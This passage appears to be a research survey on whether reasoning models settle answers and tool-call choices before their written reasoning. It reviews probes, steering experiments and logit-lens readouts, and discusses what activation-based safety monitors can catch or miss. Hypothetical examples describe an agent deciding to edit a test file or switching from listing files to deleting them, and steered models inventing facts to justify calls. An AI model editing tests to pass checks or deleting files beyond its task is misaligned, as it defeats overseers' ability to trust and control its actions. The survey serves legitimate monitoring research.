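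At least some models do write "wait" more often after mistakes. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences of 73.7% of the errors, but also after 25.4% of correct passages. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%, so the word is a different signal in the two versions of the model.

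We can infer even less from the absence of "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs starting from models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. Models mostly learn the word from training text that contains it.

Traces that use these words more often are not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that the average probability of starting a paragraph with "wait" was 25.8% in traces that ended wrong and 15.4% in those that ended right. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) likewise found that changes of course within a trace were rare and generally went with lower accuracy. Hard questions probably cause both the words and the errors. When Hwang and colleagues prevented the distilled R1 from using "wait" and other words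 associated with wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, so the words seem to help slightly.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Scalena and colleagues, who found "wait" about as common after the commitment boundary as before it. They compared positions within a trace, whereas Boppana and colleagues got their clearest result by comparing whole traces. A trace with many remarks like "wait" is more likely to contain real uncertainty, but the positions of those remarks don't reliably show where the uncertainty ended.

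### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the probe can detect that the answer is settled, the rest of the reasoning may be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace the first time the probe's confidence in any answer reached a threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. The figures below come from the paper and from results they published on Goodfire's website.

| Model and questions | Threshold | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
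|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 95% | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 95% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 95% | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 95% | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The last column shows accuracy as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. For example, 96.7% means that a model that usually gets 90% of questions right would get about 87% right. The 100.8% amounts to roughly one extra correct answer on a test of 157 questions, so it isn't evidence that stopping early improves accuracy.

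Boppana and colleagues report savings in their abstract of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". The GPQA-Diamond figure is close to the results at the 95% threshold, but the MMLU figure is well above the 67.7% that R1 saved at that threshold. It presumably comes from a lower threshold, which stops traces sooner and usually reduces accuracy further. The 68% and 33% figures are better to cite for R1 because their threshold and accuracy are known.

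These savings depend on calibration, meaning answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. R1's probe was well calibrated on both sets of questions. The gpt-oss-120b probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a threshold chosen on MMLU would stop some of the model's harder traces too soon. In the Python example, a 90% threshold could have stopped R1 at answer B, before its reasoning accounted for the Python version.

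Another approach is to train the model to write less performative text. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to filter a model's reinforcement learning and reported less performative text on all four of its tasks. On programming problems, its measure of such text fell from 0.267 to 0.076. The effect on accuracy there is unclear, because the trained model scored higher than the ordinary one in checks during training but lower in the final test (18.3% against 21.4%). On MMLU-Redux, the measure was only 0.016 before the change. That figure isn't comparable with R1's 0.417, because *Drop the Act* defines performative text differently.

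### Four options and no test of cause

Multiple-choice questions make the probe's task much easier because it only has to choose among four letters, which are fixed in advance and play the same role in every question. Open questions have no such list, and an agent's next action may be missing from the training labels. Both benchmarks also test knowledge, so the results may not carry over to a choice such as whether to edit a test file.

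A more basic limit is that a probe can predict an answer without identifying its cause. It may only be detecting something that tends to accompany the answer, such as a familiar phrase in option B. Forced answering makes this less likely to be the full explanation on MMLU, because when the two methods disagreed at the start of R1's traces, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe's prediction did. The model could therefore usually produce the letter itself at that point. But forcing the model to answer may cause it to choose.

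By comparing predictions, Boppana and colleagues showed that R1's answers to easy questions are usually predictable long before the text reveals them. They did not test whether the activations that the probe reads also determine the answer. That would require steering, which means altering the activations to see whether the answer changes.

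## Tool-use decisions that can be predicted before any reasoning is written

In April 2026, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined prediction with steering to study the choice agents constantly make between calling a tool, such as a weather lookup, and replying in text. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small reasoning models with downloadable weights.

The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and a combination of two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). When2Call pairs each request with a list of tools, which can be empty. A tool call is the right response to about 57% of its requests. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that it can't help. In one part of BFCL, an available tool fits the request, and in the other, none does.

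### Predictable at both ends of the trace

The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, from just before the first reasoning token to just after the last. Each probe read one token's activations and predicted what the model would do, whether or not that was the right response.

Before any reasoning was written, the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes before the reasoning and at its last token predicted the same choice in over 80% of cases, and the last-token prediction almost always matched what the model did.

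An AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with 80% agreement because AUROC measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions. If the scores for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, and both outcomes are equally common, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to about 88% correct predictions and 0.90 to about 82%. Two unrelated predictions that each chose "tool" 57% of the time would agree in 51% of cases, so 80% is well above chance. The early and late predictions still differed in up to one case in five. The model may have changed its decision in some of these cases, and the early probe may have been wrong in others.

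Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. A simpler explanation, which also applies to Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes, is that the token 5% of the way through a trace can be any word, whereas the tokens at either end play the same role in every trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found the same high-low-high curve for the choice between refusing and complying, with an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948 at the first reasoning token.

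### How much the request gives away

The prompt contains much of what determines whether the model calls a tool. If the tool list is empty, the model has nothing to call, so a probe can predict correctly just by detecting the empty list. In BFCL, requests with and without a fitting tool come from different sets of questions, so differences in style could also help the probe. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text, so we can't tell how much of the early AUROC comes from these cues.

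A request can contain strong cues about which tool it calls for. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a separate embedding model identified the correct tool 75% of the time from the request alone. Reading the tested models' own activations was more accurate for only one of them.

*Why2Speak* made the missing comparison between a probe and a text-only classifier, for an assistant that must decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Before any reasoning was written, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.664 and the text-only classifier had 0.631, a difference within the margin of error. The paper compared conversations only with others of the same type, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising where an example came from. On longer conversations, the probe did somewhat better than the text-only classifier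 before the reasoning began.

The early activations in that study contained more information about the situation than about the choice. A probe identified which of five kinds of gap a conversation contained, such as a factual error that needed correcting, with 50.6% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 33.5%, while the choice had become easy to read from the activations. The same model showed the opposite pattern after it was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, and its choice could be read at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

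Refusals by a medical model show a similar separation. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of safety concern while the model was still reading the request in 11 of 14 requests that it refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to answer. When the model complied with an unsafe request, the same signs of concern appeared but no refusal formed. The samples are small, but they show how a probe could predict most refusals from signs of concern, before the model has decided whether to refuse.

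One way to separate a request's need for a tool from the model's choice to call one is to train a probe on each, as *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) does. The cases where need and choice differ are the informative ones, because in all the others a probe that reads only the need would score as well as one that reads the choice.

### Steering towards and away from a tool

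Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction from activations just before the reasoning, as the difference between the average for examples with a tool call and the average for those without:

steered activations = original activations + α × (tool average − no-tool average).

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. The table gives the share of examples in which steering flipped the model's choice, out of 100 for each model, benchmark and direction. None of these examples were used to build the steering vector. The three strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30 because its activations were much larger.

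| Model and benchmark | Pushed | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from a tool | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a tool | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from a tool | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a tool | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from a tool | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a tool | 3% | 13% | 21% |
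| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from a tool | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a tool | 29% | 52% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic benchmark. It flipped no choices, so the flips in the table are not just the result of disturbing the model. The direction used in the table is clearly related to tool calling, but even strong steering with it left most choices unchanged in four of the eight rows, and steering GLM-Z1-9B away from tools on When2Call had almost no effect.

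In the paper's main example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Before any reasoning was written, the probe estimated a 0.16 probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play audio. With strong steering, it wrote that the request was about playing music, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made that call.

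Two language models judged how steering had changed the text. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on the When2Call benchmark. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Most of these requests offered no good reason for a call, so the model could hardly have argued for one without inventing something. The inventions are therefore weaker evidence of rationalisation than they seem. When steering suppressed a call on the same benchmark, the most common change was longer hesitation, which occurred in 18 of 27 cases.

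Steering left some decisions unchanged. When asked for the weather in the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, Qwen3-4B wrote more than three times as much reasoning under steering, including doubts about whether the tool accepted states, but made the same call as it had without steering.

### When the steering acted

The researchers took the direction from the moment before the reasoning, but applied it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it wrote afterwards, including the reasoning and the token where the tool call begins. The flip rates are therefore consistent with three explanations of the "baby Shark" example. The steering may have fixed the choice at the start, and the model then wrote reasoning to justify it. The steering may also have distorted the reasoning, which then led to the call, or it may have forced the call at the end.

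Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On When2Call, strong steering induced a tool call in 62% of examples with reasoning and 29% without. It suppressed a tool call in 49% of examples with reasoning and 18% without. If the state before the reasoning fixed the choice by itself, adding reasoning should make little difference. The gap suggests that some of the effect builds up while the model writes, though the steering direction might also fit the model's reasoning mode better.

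In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the early moment of decision in a model that wasn't reasoning. They built pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb, keeping only pairs where Qwen3-8B called a tool for a verb like "write" and replied in text for one like "discuss". The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction, which they added or subtracted only at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. Adding it produced a tool call in every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented one in every "write" prompt. In long customer-service tasks with many tools, steering with the same direction induced calls in 70.0% of turns that would have been text and suppressed 36.7% of calls.

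The experiment also traces how a feature of the request becomes a choice. In early layers, changing the activations at the verb alters the outcome, while in later layers the effect moves to the last token of the prompt. A probe at that last token can read a real choice because the next token starts either a tool call or a reply. In a reasoning model, hundreds of reasoning tokens come in between, so the same activations might be only a starting point for the decision. Changing the activations at only that token, then letting the model reason without further intervention, would be a much better test of the claim that the decision comes before the reasoning.

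### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso reported similar results for answers to questions in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, later revised as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five small instruction-tuned models that had not been trained to reason at length. Besides probing, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a subtly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

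| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly and the models rarely needed the reasoning, yet misleading reasoning overturned most of their correct answers. The paper describes such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later text can still override them.

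The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The researchers conclude that the models work out these answers while they write. Even on this task, however, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the correct answers, and none for two of the models. A weak probe on one token is therefore poor evidence that the answer isn't yet available.

Steering towards the opposite answer flipped more answers than random pushes of the same size, although those also flipped many at high strengths. Some steered models invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. One restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. The steering acted on every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so it may have biased the answer directly, as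 the researchers acknowledge. They also softened their main claim from flips in "over 50% of cases" to flips that happen "often".

Steering had a negligible effect in the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, even on anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering experiments because of its different architecture. When they probed it, its early predictions agreed with its late ones less often than in their two main models. The steering evidence for early decisions in reasoning models therefore comes mostly from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

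### Forecasts made before reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They gave it an empty reasoning block and forced it to answer. On 67% of the main test questions, the forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. The figures for two newer sets were 64% and 56%. Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence and raised its accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points.

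The remaining third of the answers may not have changed because of the reasoning, since the model's answers also vary from run to run. An 8-billion-parameter version gave its most common answer in only 66% of runs at the least random setting tested. The researchers' probe of the activations at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of about 0.76, predicted whether the smaller model's forecast would be correct, not what it would be. The evidence that the forecasts exist before the reasoning comes from forced answers.

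### What a monitor gains and what it misses

A reading at the end of the prompt gives a monitor the longest possible warning and takes almost no extra computation. It is most useful for deciding which cases need more attention. Sarfati and colleagues let their forecaster skip reasoning when its forced answers were concentrated on one candidate, which saved 30 to 47% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. A safety monitor could likewise use a high early score to start a more computationally intensive check, without blocking anything yet.

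An early alarm may only mean that the request is dangerous. Monitoring the medical model's safety concern wouldn't show whether the model would refuse or comply, which is the most important thing to detect.

It would also miss later changes to the decision. *ThinkBrake* reports that small reasoning models often reach a correct tool call on BFCL, continue reasoning and replace it with a wrong one. Stopping each trace at the best sentence, chosen with hindsight, would have raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.2%. That is an upper limit, because choosing with hindsight also counts lucky early guesses as correct. A probe that only distinguishes "tool" from "no tool" could miss such a switch even if it read every token, because both calls count as "tool". For example, its score would stay the same if an agent first planned to list some files and then decided to delete them.

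For a single tool call, a reading at the end of the reasoning is much more accurate than an earlier one and still comes before the tool runs. The monitor can block the call at that point, but it is too late to intervene during the reasoning.

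## Whether a readable answer is a settled decision

Even when a probe accurately predicts a model's answer early on, the model may not have decided yet. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone asks a language model to play the game and later asks which number it chose. The model could give the same answer, "7", whether it settled on 7 at the start or produced the number only when asked.

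Probes avoid that problem because they add no question to the text, but they can score well by detecting only the next word. Just before a model writes an option's name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether it is about to choose the option or reject it.

### The next word and the final answer

To separate a readable answer from a settled decision, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on activations from the same positions. One predicts which candidate the model will name next, and the other predicts its final answer. The researchers could tell the probes apart only where their targets differed, so they read the activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only in traces where it had not yet named the right one.

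The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which a model follows rules to reach one of several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B solved the puzzles with their reasoning modes off and wrote explanations because the prompt asked for them. The analysis covers only traces that ended in the correct answer.

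The two probes need different baselines. With *K* candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/*K* of the time. The next mention is never the right answer at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would score 1/(*K* − 1). Han and colleagues subtract each baseline and compare what is left:

emission gap = (next-mention accuracy − average of 1/(*K* − 1)) − (final-answer accuracy − average of 1/*K*).

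For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next mention 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. The difference between these two gains over baseline, called the emission gap, is about 70 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 57.5 points. A probe trained on random positions away from any mention scored near chance on the next mention, so the signal is specific to positions just before a mention.

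The final-answer probe did become accurate when the final answer was the next word. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer was named, accuracy had dropped to 38.9%. The answer was still available to the model, since later tokens can attend to earlier text. But a researcher who saw only the rise to 85.7% could easily mistake it for the moment of decision.

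The final-answer probe's near-chance result may still reflect a weak signal. On a larger set of 883 positions, some of them after the model had named the right answer, the probe beat its baseline by 4.5 points, a statistically significant difference. Its 3.5-point lead at the 353 main positions was not significant, perhaps only because there were fewer of them.

To test how strong a signal had to be for the probe to detect it, Han and colleagues added the activations for the correct candidate's name to the activations at each position. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, which is well above the 22.1% it achieved without the added activations. The probe could therefore detect an answer encoded this way, but the model might encode its answer differently.

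A simpler possibility is that the model had not reached an answer yet. Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.1% of these puzzles correctly when it could write an explanation first, but only 17.8%, no better than guessing, when it couldn't. If the model needs the text to solve a puzzle, it may well not have solved it by the time it names its first wrong candidate. The result is still a clear warning that a probe can read a candidate almost perfectly where there is little sign of a decision. It doesn't show that probes that find an early answer on easier questions are also reading the next word.

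### A case where the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested such questions with Qwen3-8B. This time the model reasoned in its thinking mode about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and an attention probe read the whole prefix. They tested every position where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer. Across 467 questions, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0 points and beat the final-answer probe by 62.8.

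Two further checks make this good evidence of an early answer. The final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline before the text had referred to any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.

The direction of the reversal matters more than its size, because the next mention is harder to predict than the final answer. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next mention keeps changing. Guessing a single letter for each question, even the best one chosen with hindsight, would correctly predict only 57.7% of the next mentions.

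Nobody has established what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. In a later, exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also showed a stronger result for the final answer than for the next mention, by 35.6 points at one layer. The next mention was stronger for the same model on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The task is a more plausible explanation. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question immediately, as Boppana and colleagues' results suggest, but it has to work through the rules of a DecisionDepth puzzle.

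Han and colleagues tried to settle this by running the new method on DecisionDepth, but the next-mention probes didn't train properly. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the training error ended higher than it began. They report no accuracies for those runs and point out that a probe that fails to train provides no evidence about what the activations contain.

These results also affect where to place a probe. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) read Qwen3-8B's activations at five places before the model wrote its answer, so that the answer's own text couldn't influence the reading. That precaution is sensible, but the last of the five places is immediately before the answer, where the next word is easiest to read. Readings from the four earlier places are therefore better evidence of a decision.

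### Interventions that failed their own checks

Han and colleagues also tried to find out whether the signals they had read affect what the model does. They steered the activations in layer 20 towards a different candidate, starting at the place where the model writes its answer, because steering that can't change the answer there is unlikely to reveal anything elsewhere. The steering changed none of 400 answers. They had decided beforehand that such a result would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion from it.

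They then tried a blunter method, copying the activations from just before a mention of one candidate to the position just before a mention of another. The model named the copied candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activations came from a random position in the same trace. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the next word is separate from the decision. The activations just before a word have to determine that word, so the 70.0% is about what we would expect. The tiny effect on the final answer is ambiguous, because the model could still read the whole puzzle and recover from one wrong name. The researchers rightly call the swap exploratory, since they ran it only after the steering had failed and hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

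### Confidence from the model's own probabilities

A measurement that needs no probe avoids the question of what the probe has learned. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated how probable each possible verdict was as the next thing the model would write. For a yes-or-no question, they compute

δ = ln(probability of writing the "yes" verdict now) − ln(probability of writing the "no" verdict now).

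A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative one "no". If "yes" and "no" are the only two possibilities, the probability of "yes" is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−δ)).

Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at a margin of δ = 2. At that margin, the "yes" verdict is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the "no" verdict, so it has 7.4 ÷ 8.4, or 88%, of the two verdicts' combined probability.

The 88% is easy to misread because δ depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two verdicts. For example, a model about to start its first calculation might give "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.74% and "Verdict: no" 0.10%. Then δ is 2, although the model is more than 99% likely to write something else. The measurement is a graded form of forced answering, and early in a trace it compares two continuations that the model would almost never produce.

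The commitment time is the first token before the verdict that meets three conditions:

- δ favours the verdict that the model eventually gives
- the margin is at least 2 in that direction
- δ favours the same verdict at every later token until the model writes it.

The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the written verdict. In an invented trace, δ might be 3 at token 10, −1 at token 20, 2.5 at token 30 and 6 at token 40, before the model writes "yes" at token 43. If δ stays positive from token 30 onwards, the commitment time is 30 and the lead is 13 tokens. δ was higher at token 10 than at token 30, but token 10 doesn't count because δ later became negative.

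Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which always generated its most probable next token. Resampling would be useless because every continuation from a prefix would repeat the original trace, making every prefix look decided. For most of the prompts, the model had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and the verdict. The last task was to determine whether one sum was greater than another.

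| Question | Mean lead in tokens | Mean lead, stricter format | Simple live rule correct | Tuned live rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52.1% | 100% |
| Same question, instructions reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52.1% | 100% |
| Same question, other words for yes and no | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51.0% | 96.6% |
| Is the first sum greater? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95.3% | 89.5% |

The leads of 17 to 31 tokens are long for responses that reach their verdict after about 37 to 54 tokens. But in the even-or-odd tasks, a reader can work out the answer before the verdict, because the total appears in the third line and the fourth line states whether it is even. The median lead in these tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens, about the length of the last two lines, so in a typical trace the preference seems to have settled at around the time the total appeared. The shorter leads in the stricter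 replication are consistent with this.

The comparison task gives better evidence that a preference can come before the working. Its median lead was 36 tokens when the model was right, so the preference was stable almost from the first token, perhaps because the sizes of the numbers often make the answer easy to guess.

### Why the commitment time can't raise an alarm

The commitment time, like Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary, can be found only in a finished trace, because two of its three conditions depend on later text. A live monitor couldn't tell that token 10 in the invented trace is a false start and token 30 is not.

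Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule under which a live monitor would stop as soon as the margin was at least 2 and three readings in a row favoured the same verdict. It usually stopped near the start of the response. In the even-or-odd tasks, the verdict at that point matched the final one only about half the time, which is no better than chance, even though a margin of 2 corresponds to a computed confidence of 88%.

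Some of the measured leads are due to luck. If an early preference is random, it will match the eventual verdict in about half of the traces. In some of those it will never flip, so the trace gets a very long lead. This may be one reason the mean lead was so much longer than the median.

Live detection worked much better with rules tuned on one set of traces and tested on another. These rules were right in 89.5 to 100% of cases and fired 6 to 18 tokens before the verdict, although each test set had only 19 to 29 traces. Each rule could also fire only after between 35% and 75% of the response had passed. A monitor can estimate that point in a five-line form but not in an open-ended trace.

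The measurement tracks the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the comparison task, the model gave 10 wrong verdicts out of 64, and 8 of those 10 traces had a commitment time, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. This is an advantage for monitoring, where the goal is to predict what the model will do.

A probe can estimate δ from the activations, which would save computing the probabilities of both verdicts at every token. Within one version of the prompt, the probe's estimates correlated with the real values at about 0.95. When the researchers trained the probe on other versions and tested it on the reworded instructions, the correlation fell to 0.44. A monitor built this way might therefore need new training data for each new prompt format.

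Steering gave little evidence that δ reflects something that controls the verdict. The strongest setting moved δ by an average of 0.12 in the intended direction, compared with an average margin of 2.58. It changed no final verdicts in a small test.

### Looking at a layer before the last

A model converts the activations of its last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped computing there. For example, if the lens gives "B" a probability of 0.7 in layer 20 of 32, the activations in that layer already point towards writing "B".

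The logit lens needs no training, but it relies on earlier layers encoding tokens the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this assumption fails for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate conversion for each layer.

Comparing layers can also show which of two signals comes first. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of models that silently pick one of two sides, found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the choice. A logit-lens readout showed a preference for one side's first token at a median layer of 4.5, while the "commitment" signal along that direction appeared only at layer 11. The study concludes that the direction reflects a preference already present in earlier layers.

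Li and colleagues used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token after each reasoning step, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The 61.9% agreement reported earlier is the average share of steps where both were true or both were false. That share ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to 91.6% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

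Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether 61.9% agreement is low. Two independent labels that are each true 30% of the time would agree on 58% of steps, because 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Some of the variation also looks like a side effect of the measurement. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 19.3% at 14 billion and 89.7% at 32 billion, and it would be strange for the timing of decisions to change that much and then change back.

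### Following the correct answer instead of the model's choice

A more serious problem is that the readout follows the correct answer's token. If a model settles on option C in its first sentence and the correct answer is B, the readout for B can stay low throughout, and the method records no commitment. The readout can also stay high while the written reasoning reaches a wrong answer. On one science question, Llama-3.1-8B's readout for the correct option stayed at 0.89 or above for 15 steps, while its written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. Following the correct answer is therefore often unsuitable for monitoring, and a choice such as whether to delete a file may not have a correct answer.

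The text label has a similar weakness. It counts the answer as reached when the correct string appears, even if the model is only considering that answer or is about to reject it.

Li and colleagues sort the mismatches between readout and text into five kinds. The shares below are of 168,302 detections.

| Kind of mismatch | What the researchers look for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | readout and text disagree, and the readout barely changes | 58.0% |
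| Hidden reasoning | the readout jumps, but the text's answer status stays the same | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | readout and text disagree, and the readout is confident | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | several steps of disagreement end without any correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | the readout reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The kinds of mismatch overlap heavily. In one audit, 68.4% of mismatched steps met more than one definition, and contradictory states and premature convergence had a correlation of 0.94 across traces.

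Li and colleagues interpret the largest group as text that the model writes after it has committed to an answer. Some traces fit that description well. In one planning problem, a distilled R1 had a readout above 0.8 from the first step and wrote more than 30 further steps. But the definition requires only that the readout barely changes, so a step also qualifies if the text has already named the answer and the readout stays near zero. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, meaning the readout didn't run at least two steps ahead of the text. The 58.0% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of the mismatch is post-decision text.

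One of the "hidden reasoning" examples looks much like the next-word effect. In a problem about the smallest value of an expression, Qwen2.5-14B derived in step 2 that the value had to be at least 16. The readout for the answer was 0.00 at that step and rose to 1.00 only at step 3, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the readout may capture the answer's token here rather than the model's knowledge of the solution.

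Their best evidence that the extra steps are idle is that accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points when they replaced a confabulated step with one from another trace, compared with 2.0 points when they did the same to a neighbouring step. On the logic benchmark PrOntoQA, however, replacing the supposedly idle steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so such steps aren't idle on every task.

They also cut traces at confabulated steps and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. Part of this difference is probably due to selection, because they cut each trace at the confabulated step where the correct answer's readout was highest, and a forced answer is more likely to be correct there.

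To test for cause, Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer's token from the activations and let the model continue. In the most extreme case, this changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 problems. They tried four strengths and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At the strong settings, some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. A model that can no longer write a word can't give it as an answer, even if it has decided on that answer, so this intervention doesn't separate the decision from the word either.

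### Controls for a claim about a decision point

Before claiming to have found a decision point, a researcher should test a competing target at the same position. In the invented trace from the beginning, the agent mentions the test file in sentence 4. A probe for "edit the test" might respond to that mention, so the researcher should train a second probe to predict which file the agent will name next. The comparison is most useful in traces where the agent goes on to name one file and change another.

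Each target also needs its own baseline. For a multiple-choice probe, this may be the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter. For agreement between two labels, it is the agreement expected by chance. If the probe finds nothing, the researcher needs something like Han and colleagues' planted signal to show that the probe could have found an answer.

A causal test is harder to get right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examined the carried digits in addition problems, where the correct effect of an intervention is known exactly. At the end of the prompt, probes detected whether a column received a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, against a baseline of 57%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction favored the answer with the opposite carry no more than pushing them in random directions did. Copying activations between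 matched problems never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. The model may still use the carries in a form that these interventions missed. As with Han and colleagues' steering, a failed intervention is informative only if the same method succeeds in a case where it should work.

The same study shows why an early answer must also persist to count as a decision. On 100 addition problems, two versions of a small OLMo model answered 98% and 99% correctly without written reasoning. Their forced answers were right only 17 to 22% of the time after two-thirds of a reasoning trace, and 89 to 96% of the time after the complete trace. Unfinished working may bias the forced answer towards a partial result. Testing only at the prompt would have placed the decision there, because the models could already give the correct answer, even though they usually gave a different one when stopped two-thirds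 of the way through.

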